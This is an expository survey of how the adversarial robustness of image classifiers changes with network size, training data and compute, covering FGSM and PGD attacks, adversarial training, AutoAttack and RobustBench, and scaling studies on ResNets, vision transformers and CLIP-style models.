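# How the adversarial robustness of vision models changes with scale

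## What robust accuracy measures

Image classifiers are programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The best ones are neural networks, which do very well on ordinary photographs. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify a picture, and that other networks often misclassify the same altered picture. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered each image within a stated limit.

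Clean and robust accuracy can differ widely. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for classifiers that resist attack, includes one undefended network for comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. That network scores 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust. Researchers who study scale want to know whether robust accuracy rises with bigger networks, more training pictures and more computing power. The answer depends on how much the attacker may change each picture and how good the attack is.

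### One photograph, one step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe. They took a photograph and GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. To train a network, one adjusts its weights so as to lower a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class little probability. The attacker leaves the weights alone and works out how the loss would change with each colour value in the picture. This is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and one backward pass through the network yields all of it. The attacker then moves every colour value by the same small amount ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

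x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

In this formula x is the image, y its correct class, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The attack is called the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. In the demonstration ε was 0.007, which in GoogLeNet's number format is the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record. The result is the best-known picture in the field, a panda that the network classifies as a gibbon. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also uses it.

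Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes to an image can have a large effect because they add up across many inputs. They used a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight. The total grows with the number of inputs, and a 224-by-224 colour image has about 150,000 of them. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its effects on the output cancel out on average. Training on noisy images hardly helps either. A network they trained on random noise of size ε still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples of handwritten digits.

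*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the main assumption of the linear explanation of adversarial examples, that a network behaves linearly between an image and its attacked version, and found the network more non-linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. FGSM still works, and the combined effect of many small pixel changes may well be part of the reason, even if strict linearity is not.

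### What 8/255 allows

A threat model states what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. For the first half, researchers mostly limit the size of the perturbation δ, the list of all changes to the colour values, and they measure that size in one of three ways:

- The ℓ∞ size is the largest single change.
- The ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary length of δ.
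- The ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes.

A digital photograph stores each pixel as three colour values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Networks usually take these values divided by 255. Under the usual ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10, 8/255, an attacker can therefore change every colour value in the image at once, each by up to eight levels, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. On ImageNet the usual limit is 4/255.

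The other two limits, ℓ2 and ℓ1, suit different attacks, so robust accuracy under one limit does not convert into robust accuracy under another. RobustBench's ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker can spread that evenly over a picture's 3,072 colour values, changing each by little more than two levels, or use it all to change a single value by 127. An ℓ1 limit caps the total change, which suits changes to a few pixels even better. An attack that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

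*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the leaderboard, relies on limits to how much an image can be altered, which researchers chose so that its true class should stay the same. Later tests with human viewers found that the true class of some images changes within these limits.

### Many small steps

FGSM jumps once, to the edge of the limit, on the strength of a gradient measured at the starting point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a multi-step version the standard attack. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats this update:

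δₜ₊₁ = Proj( δₜ + α · sign(∇ L(f(x + δₜ), y)) )

The attack begins at δ₀, a random perturbation inside the limit. At each step the attacker computes the gradient at the current altered image x + δₜ, keeps only its sign, and moves every colour value by the step size α. Proj then moves any value outside the limit back to the limit. On CIFAR-10 α is typically 2/255, so a colour value 7 levels above its original would move to 9 levels above, and Proj would return it to 8.

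Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the losses they reached were nearly the same. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to resist PGD resists such attackers in general. Their own CIFAR-10 network, trained against a seven-step PGD attack, shows how much the choice of attack matters:

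| Attack (ℓ∞, 8/255) | Network whose gradients the attacker used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained without any defence | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy with the same defence | 64.2% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |

Anyone who had tested this network only with pictures made on an undefended copy would have called it almost perfectly robust.

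### Training against the attack, and what it costs

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a problem with two layers:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximization finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower that worst-case loss. In practice, the trainer attacks each batch of images with PGD and then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked images. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions. Neural networks violate its conditions, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily. The strength of the inner attack matters, because the networks they trained with FGSM at large ε overfitted to FGSM perturbations and had no resistance to PGD.

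Many later experiments use TRADES, a variant introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). Its loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the ordinary loss on the clean image, which favours clean accuracy. The second is the largest gap an attacker can create between the network's predictions for the clean and the altered image, multiplied by a weight β. This term pushes the boundary between classes away from the training images, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

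Adversarial training takes much more compute than normal training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured compute in units of one forward pass, the computation that turns an image into a prediction. A normal training iteration takes about three units: one for the forward pass and about two for the backward pass that computes gradients for the weights. Their adversarial iteration uses ten PGD steps, each with a forward pass and a one-unit backward pass that computes gradients for the image only, which makes 20 units. One more forward pass supplies the predictions on the clean image. The TRADES loss then needs two forward passes and a backward pass over twice as many images, which adds six units. The total is 27 units, nine times as much as a normal iteration. By the same count, a 20-step attack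 would make it nearly 16 times as much.

### Weak attacks and inflated scores

Strictly, a network is robust on an image only if it gives the right class for every allowed perturbation. Croce and colleagues point out that checking this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which makes it impractical at scale. Researchers instead run an attack and count how often it fails. But an attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack is weak, so the result is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Mathematical proofs can supply a lower bound, usually far below the measured figure. In a rare case listed on RobustBench, the two bounds nearly meet. A small network has 32.24% provable and 32.64% measured robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

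For years the upper bounds on robust accuracy were loose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed much of this to ordinary PGD's fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. The step size strongly affects the result, and researchers had to guess it. The loss fails when a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, because the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's raw output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, although it changes none of the network's decisions. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, and PGD worked far better once they divided the defence's scores by a constant.

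Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that survived the ones before:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of twice the limit and halves them whenever progress stalls, then resumes from the best point so far.
2. Auto-PGD with a different loss, which divides the lead of the correct class by the gap between the highest and the third-highest score, so that rescaling the scores has no effect.
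3. FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and only queries the network, up to 5,000 times per image.

AutoAttack needs no tuning, so researchers can't make their own defence look stronger by tuning the attack poorly. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points.

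AutoAttack can fail too, so RobustBench restricts what it accepts. An entry must have generally nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation procedure while it classifies. Defences that break these rules often just make gradients harder to use. The organisers rerun the evaluation, and they mark a score as unverified if the entry lacks a public paper or a copy of the trained network. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks, because a gradient-free attack should not beat attacks with full access to the network.

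The leaderboard lists both AutoAttack accuracy and the best known accuracy, which is the lowest that any attack has produced. In April 2026 the network with the highest AutoAttack accuracy, 75.28%, ranked second. It adds an operation called MeanSparse to an already trained network that scores 73.71%. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced the new network's accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the original. Another defence, which adds a block called a stable neural ODE to a different network, fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, while the network without the block scores 66.56%. The worst case is k-Winners-Take-All, whose paper claimed 52.4%; AutoAttack gave 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times gave 7.40%.

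These are exceptions, since the two columns agree to within 0.13 points for all but five of the 99 rows, though that may partly mean that nobody has attacked the other models as hard. The ordinary adversarially trained networks that make up most scaling studies probably have the most reliable figures on the list. Some studies use tests that need less computation for their curves. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted theirs to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

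### Attackers with and without gradients

Every attack in the table above uses a network's gradients, as do the first three in AutoAttack. Researchers call an attack white-box when the gradients come from the target itself. The attacker knows the target's weights and searches for the worst allowed change to each image. RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker throughout. A black-box attacker has no access to the target's weights or gradients. Square Attack is a black-box attack, and so is an attack prepared on another network and then transferred to the target.

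Blur, fog, a mask over part of the picture or a change of artistic style also need no access to the network, but unlike with Square Attack, usually nobody searches for the version that does the most damage. RobustBench scores such "common corruptions" by plain accuracy, averaged over corruption types and severity levels. The changes are easy to see and often far larger than 8/255.

Resistance to corruptions such as fog does not guarantee resistance to adversarial attacks, or vice versa. In a test that Croce and colleagues include in the leaderboard's documentation, an undefended network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under the heaviest artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks managed 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Under AutoAttack, the undefended network scores zero, below all three. Fog is an unfavourable example for adversarial training, which does help on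 CIFAR-10 when results are averaged over all corruption types. Still, a finding that larger models cope better with blur or changed style is weak evidence about how they perform against an attacker who has their gradients.

### What counts as scale

Scale covers several quantities that researchers can raise separately, including the network's depth and width. Most CIFAR-10 work uses WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks named by depth and width. WideResNet-28-10, for example, has 28 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic version. Widening a network adds more weights than deepening it by the same factor. In Bartoldson and colleagues' list, WideResNet-28-4 has 6 million weights. Tripling its width gives 53 million, while nearly tripling its depth gives 20 million.

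The number of training images is another measure of scale. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000, so researchers add images from other sources or use generative models to make synthetic ones, now by the hundreds of millions. Compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), grows with the size of the network, the number of images it processes and the number of attack steps per image. A tenfold rise in compute can therefore mean a much larger network, many more images or a more thorough attack during training, and these changes need not have the same effect on robust accuracy.

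## Classifiers trained without a defence

The undefended network on RobustBench is a WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. A score of zero is a poor baseline for studying scale, because a network ten times larger could also score zero at 8/255 and still be somewhat harder to attack.

Each image that a network classifies correctly has a smallest perturbation that changes the answer. Robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of all images for which that smallest perturbation exceeds the budget. Suppose a small network fails on most images after a change of 0.4/255 and a large one only after 0.8/255. At a budget of 0.5/255 the large network looks far more robust, but at 4/255, the usual ImageNet limit, both score zero. Researchers therefore compare undefended networks at very small budgets, and a trend they find there can be real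 but give no protection against the standard 4/255 attack.

### Eight networks at one grey level

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of network, both trained without a defence, under an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255, one step on the 0-to-255 scale. ResNets are convolutional networks, and a suffix such as x3 marks a version three times as wide as the basic one. Vision transformers, or ViTs, cut the picture into square patches and process these as a sequence; ViT-L/16 is the "large" size with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each network had three versions, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images and then trained further on the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs.

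The attacker knew the weights and ran eight steps of PGD on 1,000 validation images. Clean accuracy on those images lay between 71.5% and 86.7%. Robust accuracy was much lower:

| Network | Parameters | Pretrained on 1.3 million images | On 12.8 million | On 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101x1 | 45 million | 2.0% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| ResNet-50x3 | 207 million | 4.8% | 13.0% | 13.4% |
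| ResNet-101x3 | 401 million | 7.3% | 14.4% | 19.5% |
| ResNet-152x4 | 965 million | 10.5% | 13.9% | 17.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 14.3% | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 86 million | 17.2% | 15.9% | 9.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 13.0% | 16.2% | 19.7% |
| ViT-L/32 | 307 million | 16.0% | 24.7% | 17.6% |

The ResNets become more robust with size. With the smallest pretraining set, robust accuracy rises from 2.0% to 10.5% as the number of parameters increases 21-fold. With the largest set, it stops rising at 401 million parameters, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues see diminishing returns beyond about 300 million.

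The effect of data is less clear. The paper concludes that pretraining on larger datasets generally improves robustness to these attacks, and six of the eight networks are more robust with the largest dataset than with the smallest, but both ViT-B networks are less robust. ViT-B/16's robust accuracy falls from 14.3% to 5.4%, while its clean accuracy on the same images rises from 77.8% to 85.6%. The paper doesn't discuss this fall. With 1,000 test images, a figure near 10% is uncertain by about two points either way, so chance can't explain the fall, though it may well explain the small dip between the two largest ResNets.

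Even the best figure, 24.7%, is far below that network's 81.9% clean accuracy on the same images, and it comes from a fairly weak attack. The attack took eight steps of one eighth of a level each, so unless it starts at a random point, a colour value reaches the limit only if all eight steps push it in the same direction. AutoAttack would probably have lowered every number in the table.

Scale appears to help more when the attack is weaker. Under FGSM, the one-step attack, the four ResNets pretrained on 300 million images score 30.6%, 40.0%, 48.8% and 52.7%, in order of size, a gain of 22 points. Under PGD, a stronger attack, the same four networks gain about ten points and the largest comes second.

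A transferred attack would have been even more misleading. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested ViTs on perturbations made for ResNets, and ResNets on perturbations made for ViTs. The ViT-B/16 trained on 300 million images keeps 85.2% accuracy on images made to fool a ResNet, but only 5.4% on images made to fool itself. In the plots, ViT perturbations line up with the patch boundaries, while ResNet perturbations show no such grid.

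### Separating size from the training recipe

The network families in that table differ in training recipe as well as size, because each was trained by its original developers. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), Su, Zhang and colleagues compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and concluded that architecture matters more to robustness than size does. Tang, Gong and colleagues objected in *Robust ART* (2021) that such comparisons ignore the effect of training techniques and cover few models and few kinds of attack. For their benchmark, RobustART, they trained 49 architectures from 15 families on ImageNet for 100 epochs with the same data augmentation. The one large difference in recipe is the optimizer, because transformers fail to train with the one they used for convolutional networks.

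RobustART includes nine attacks, each at three strengths. The ℓ∞ budgets are 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255. RobustART's strictest score, worst-case robustness, counts an image only if the network withstands all the attacks. The score seems to be a share of the images that the network classified correctly before the attacks, because one adversarially trained network in the study has 75.8% worst-case robustness and only 74.7% clean accuracy. It would therefore be somewhat higher than robust accuracy.

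In most model families, including ResNets, larger models are more robust to attacks limited to 0.5/255. Lightweight designs for phones, such as MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, show no consistent trend. EfficientNets become less robust to ℓ∞ attacks as they grow, but more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Tang and colleagues suspect that input size is the reason, because larger EfficientNets also take larger images. The three smallest take images 224, 240 and 260 pixels across. That would fit the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that small changes add up across inputs. An ℓ2 limit caps the combined size of the changes, so extra pixels need not help the attacker much.

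They tested the suspicion with supernets, large networks from which many smaller ones can be cut. They drew 50 subnetworks from each of three supernets and varied only the input size. In all three, subnetworks with larger inputs were less adversarially robust. Another 600 subnetworks of varying overall size repeated the earlier pattern. Larger subnetworks were more robust in the two ResNet supernets but not in the one built from MobileNetV3.

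Other choices in architecture and training matter about as much as size. WideResNet-101-2 and RepVGG-B3, two convolutional networks with nearly the same number of parameters and the same clean accuracy, score 36.6% and 23.7% under PGD at 0.5/255. When Tang and colleagues changed the optimizer for a MobileNetV3, its score under PGD rose from 11.4% to 21.6%. Averaging the weights over the course of training raised a RegNetX network's score from 19.6% to 24.2% against a momentum version of PGD at 0.5/255. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class, raised the score of an MLP-Mixer (a network without convolutions or attention) from 0.2% to 8.3% under PGD at 2/255. This last gain was measured with only one attack, and part of it may reflect a failure of PGD rather than greater robustness.

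In RobustART, Tang and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K, the larger ImageNet collection, lowered worst-case robustness for both convolutional networks and ViTs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also measured a fall for ViT-B/16, but found that the same pretraining made every ResNet more robust, especially the smallest. Tang and colleagues required the network to withstand nine attacks, including ℓ1 and ℓ2 ones, and pretrained their networks themselves. Either difference could explain the disagreement, and I would not draw a general rule about data from either study.

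### From half a level to eight

RobustART also shows how fast undefended networks run out of robustness. Its ViT-B/16 is fourth of the 49 networks in the worst-case ranking. These are its scores, next to those of two other undefended networks and of a ViT-B/16 that saw attacked and clean images in equal numbers during training:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Worst case, ℓ∞ budget 0.5/255 | 2/255 | 8/255 |
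|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, shared recipe | 66.7% | 22.3% | 0.06% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16, recipe tuned for transformers | 75.1% | 18.7% | 0.04% | 0.0% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16, shared recipe | 62.6% | 19.9% | 0.10% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16, half of each batch attacked | 70.0% | 51.7% | 22.3% | 7.6% |

At 2/255, half the usual ImageNet limit, the first network withstands the attacks on about one image in 1,600. If a network that high in the ranking has almost no robustness at this limit, any trend with size would be very hard to detect there. The better training recipe raises clean accuracy by more than eight points but does not improve robustness at any budget. Training on attacked images raises all three scores without changing the size of the network.

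The ranking of networks can also change with the perturbation budget. Under PGD at 0.5/255, DeiT transformers are more robust than the ResNeXt family of convolutional networks, but at 2/255 the order reverses. So we can't infer from a comparison at 0.5/255 which network would be more robust at a larger budget, or whether either would have usable robustness at 4/255.

### Masks, fog and paintings

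The largest recent study of scale in undefended models uses no gradients at all. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks fall into six categories:

- random shifts of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
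- semi-transparent circles over the whole picture, modelled on the overlays in hCaptcha puzzles, at four opacities;
- grids of nested polygons, in seven versions that differ in shape, density and opacity;
- the main object cut out and pasted onto a black or noisy background;
- ImageNet-C, a set of 19 corruptions such as noise, blur and weather, at five severities;
- ImageNet-R, 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

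They measure the attack success rate, the share of images the model first classified correctly but gets wrong after the change. For ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, they estimate it from the drop in accuracy. In their checks, this estimate was about three points too low on average. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six categories, so the two kinds of mask make up a third of it.

Across the 36 models, two separate fits describe this score in percent:

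success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(training images)

success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(parameters)

Training on ten times as many images is associated with an attack success rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and having ten times as many parameters with one 13.4 points lower. The formula for images gives a success rate of about 36% for a model trained on 1.2 million images and 23% for one trained on 22 billion, a small improvement for 18,000 times the data.

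Even that is probably too generous to data. Models with more training images tend also to be larger, and in this sample the correlation between the two is 0.59. A fit on data alone credits data with part of what size does. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both at once:

success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

In the joint fit, the effect of ten times more data shrinks from 3.2 points to half a point, while the effect of size barely changes. Models in this collection trained on ten times as many images also had about 1.6 times as many parameters, and those extra parameters alone account for 2.7 points in the joint fit. Zimmerli and colleagues defend the separate fits as realistic because nobody trains huge models on tiny datasets. That describes practice fairly, but the joint fit is better for estimating how more images would affect a model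 of fixed size. Its estimates still call for caution because the paper gives no margin of error for the coefficients.

The DINOv2 models give the clearest evidence that size matters here, because all four of these vision transformers were trained without labels on the same curated set of 142 million images. The smallest, with 23 million parameters, has an average attack success rate of 32.6%. The next two reach 22.1% and 12.6%, and the largest, with 1.14 billion parameters, reaches 10.3%, the lowest of all 36 models. Over this fifty-fold range of size, the rate falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase, very close to the general fit.

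The rest of the collection is less orderly:

| Model | Parameters | Training images | Average success rate | On ImageNet-R | Most successful single alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 1.2 million | 47.5% | 56.5% | 99.6% |
| SwinV2-L | 198 million | 14 million | 16.8% | 29.7% | 47.2% |
| DINOv2-S | 23 million | 142 million | 32.6% | 40.7% | 95.0% |
| DINOv2-G | 1.14 billion | 142 million | 10.3% | 17.9% | 26.6% |
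| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 986 million | 5 billion | 22.8% | 6.9% | 87.4% |
| SigLIP-B/16 | 203 million | 22 billion | 30.5% | 8.0% | 83.1% |
| SigLIP2-SO400 | 1.14 billion | 22 billion | 15.6% | 4.0% | 65.9% |
| PaliGemma | 2.92 billion | 22 billion | 32.0% | 15.1% | 96.5% |

CLIP and SigLIP learn from web images and their captions. Zimmerli and colleagues tested the CLIP models by zero-shot classification, which compares an image with the names of the classes and needs no training on those classes. SwinV2-L, a transformer trained on labelled photographs, is more robust than a CLIP model with five times its parameters and more than 350 times its training data. PaliGemma is the largest model in the study and was trained on the most images. The joint fit predicts an attack success rate of about 14% for it, but the actual rate is 32%. The comparison is a little unfair to PaliGemma, which was not built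 for classification. The researchers froze it and trained only a final classification layer on its output, for a single pass through ImageNet.

Web-crawled data also seems to be worth less per image. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted separate lines to models trained on curated and web-crawled data. The slopes were nearly the same, with the attack success rate falling about 4.4 points for each tenfold increase in dataset size, but the line for web-crawled data was almost seven points higher. Extended to a success rate of zero, the lines gave 263 trillion images for curated data and 7.65 quadrillion for web-crawled data. These figures should not be taken as forecasts, since even the smaller is more than 10,000 times the size of the largest dataset in the study, but they illustrate how slowly the success rate falls as datasets grow.

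For CLIP ViT-L/14, the average success rate ranges from 27.1% for a version trained on 400 million images to 18.5% for one trained on two billion. But the rate is 24.3% for a version trained on 2.5 billion images and 23.1% for one trained on 1.4 billion. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this to how carefully the data was selected. That is plausible, though the versions come from separate projects that may have differed in other ways. Selection can also reduce robustness. Training on one heavily filtered set of two billion images gave good resistance to colour shifts but poor resistance to dense masks, perhaps because the filter removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

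Training data helps most with changes of style. On ImageNet-R the success rate falls from 56.5% for ResNet-50 to 4.0% for SigLIP2-SO400. Most models trained on captioned web images stay at 11% or lower, while DINOv2-G, the best model overall, has 17.9%. Zimmerli and colleagues' explanation is that large web collections probably already contain paintings and sketches, so these pictures are not very unusual for the models. Noise, blur and weather effects are rarer in such collections, and training data helps less with them.

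A small experiment on masks fits the same idea. Zimmerli and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 for three more epochs with polygon masks on half the images. They then had several models and six people sort pictures covered by the densest mask, at its highest opacity, into ten easily distinguished classes. The people got 93.3% right, which suggests that the masks leave the objects recognisable. The ordinary ResNet-50 got 26.2% right and the version trained on masks got 87.2%, slightly more than a DINOv2 model with over three times as many parameters. The mask-trained model also resisted masks with other shapes and angles, but it was much less resistant to masks in colours it had not seen.

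### Why these gains don't carry over to gradient attacks

Zimmerli and colleagues' attacks do not adapt to the model. Each picture receives the same circle pattern, the same fog or a random change of hue, and the score averages over the results. Even a crude search for the worst case removes much of the apparent robustness. The last column of the table reports the attack success rate for the single alteration that worked best against each model. For CLIP ViT-H/14, this raises the rate from 22.8% to 87.4%. The same alteration is used for every picture, so an attacker who could pick the best one for each picture would do at least as well.

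A model can also become more robust to visible changes in an image while remaining vulnerable to small perturbations computed from its own weights. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues increased ViT-B/16's pretraining set from 1.3 million to 12.8 million and then 300 million images, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 65.8% and then 67.7% on ImageNet-C, and from 21.9% to 38.0% and then 53.0% on ImageNet-R. Its accuracy under PGD at 1/255 fell from 14.3% to 10.3% and then 5.4%. When Tang and colleagues pretrained a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21K, its ImageNet-C score also rose, from 29.9 to 50.2, while its worst-case robustness fell.

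Zimmerli and colleagues list the lack of gradient attacks as a limitation of their study and leave future work to check whether the trends hold under such attacks. Other researchers have attacked CLIP and similar encoders with gradients. For networks trained on labelled images, the white-box figures above stop at 300 million pretraining images and just under a billion parameters. At that scale, the largest ResNet classified 17.9% of the pictures correctly against a change of one grey level.

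## Network width and depth in adversarial training

In adversarial training, a network has to correctly classify every allowed alteration of each training picture, not just the picture itself as in standard training. On CIFAR-10, these alterations fill a box with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value in the picture. Mądry and colleagues argued that a network needs more capacity, meaning more units and weights, to classify whole boxes correctly than to classify single points.

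An example with three points shows why robust classification can require a larger network. Two points of class A lie at (0, 1) and (4, 1), and one point of class B lies at (2, 0), so a horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the classes. If an attacker can move each point by up to 0.6 in both coordinates, the positions each point can reach form a square. The squares don't overlap, so a classifier can still label every reachable position correctly. But no straight line can separate the classes, because B's square reaches up to 0.6 while the A squares on either side reach down to 0.4. The boundary has to rise over B's square and come down on both sides, and a network needs extra units to make those bends. This example doesn't show how many extra units photographs require, so Mądry and colleagues ran experiments.

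### Networks too small to train

Mądry and colleagues began with MNIST, which consists of small grey images of handwritten digits. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than on CIFAR-10. Their smallest network had a convolutional layer with two filters, another with four, and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They then repeatedly doubled the network's size. Under PGD training, the small networks predicted the same digit for every image, although standard training could make them accurate.

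A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth for every image has a loss of about 2.3, and no attacker can raise it. A small network that tells digits apart can have a higher worst-case loss, and training then drives it back towards the constant answer. This did not happen to the final MNIST network, which had 16 times as many filters and units as the smallest. Its accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% against 100-step PGD repeated from 20 random starting points.

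Later work suggests that the collapse is partly a failure of the training procedure. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu et al., 2020) showed that a large enough perturbation budget always turns a linear model into a constant classifier. It also found that large budgets make it hard for deep networks to leave the poor region where training starts, and that raising the budget gradually helps. In the MNIST experiments of *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022), which used a changed training objective, only one network collapsed, at the lowest capacity and in one setting. Plain PGD training still fails below a certain network size, but that size depends on the training recipe.

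### Ten times wider on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide, which has roughly 100 times as many weights. They trained both networks in three ways and attacked them at 8/255:

| Training | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Narrow | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.0036 |
| Standard | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.0037 |
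| On FGSM images | Narrow | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| On FGSM images | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0056 |
| On PGD images | Narrow | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| On PGD images | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

Width helped the undefended network a little, but it did not improve the PGD accuracy of the networks trained on FGSM images. With PGD training, the wide network gained 7.9 points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points under PGD.

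The last column gives the loss on the kind of image used in training. For the PGD-trained networks it falls about fifty-fold, from 1.11 to 0.0218. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 33% and 98% on the correct class. The wide network therefore fitted the attacked versions of its training images almost perfectly but generalised poorly to new images, classifying fewer than half of the attacked test images correctly.

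The wide network also kept a slightly smaller share of its correct classifications under the 20-step attack, a measure the table doesn't list. Of the test images each network classified correctly when clean, the narrow network still classified 55.0% correctly under attack, and the wide network 52.5%. The wide network's gain in robust accuracy came entirely from its higher clean accuracy.

Width helped more against attacks prepared on another network. When the attacker ran 7-step PGD on a separately trained copy with the same defence, the narrow network reached 57.7% accuracy and the wide one 64.2%.

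### ResNets with hundreds of layers

ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, so fitting attacked versions of them all should be much harder. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) tested whether depth helps on ImageNet by training ResNets with 152 to 638 layers against a 30-step attack at every training step.

In these experiments, the attacker had a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the common ImageNet limit, but had to make the model assign each image to a class chosen at random from the thousand. This is much harder than causing any misclassification, so the scores can't be compared directly with AutoAttack results at 4/255.

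Xie and Yuille had to correct a problem in their training method before they could study depth. A ResNet-152 trained on clean and attacked images together scored 56.2% against a 10-step attack, while the same network trained on attacked images alone scored 52.5%. Against a 2,000-step attack, the first scored 20.9% and the second 39.2%. They traced the weakness to batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using averages over the current batch of images. Clean and attacked images have different averages, and a mixed batch combines them. Holding the averages constant for the last ten epochs of training on attacked images raised the score from 39.2% to 42.2%. A study of depth that used the mixture and a short attack would have greatly overstated the networks' robustness.

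With the corrected recipe, depth helped at every step:

| Network | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 52.4% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 53.8% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 55.5% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 57.2% | 46.7% |

Robust accuracy rose by about two points for each doubling of depth, at about the same rate from 152 to 338 layers as from 338 to 638. The individual steps are less certain than the overall trend, because changing only the batch size moved ResNet-152's score by up to 1.4 points.

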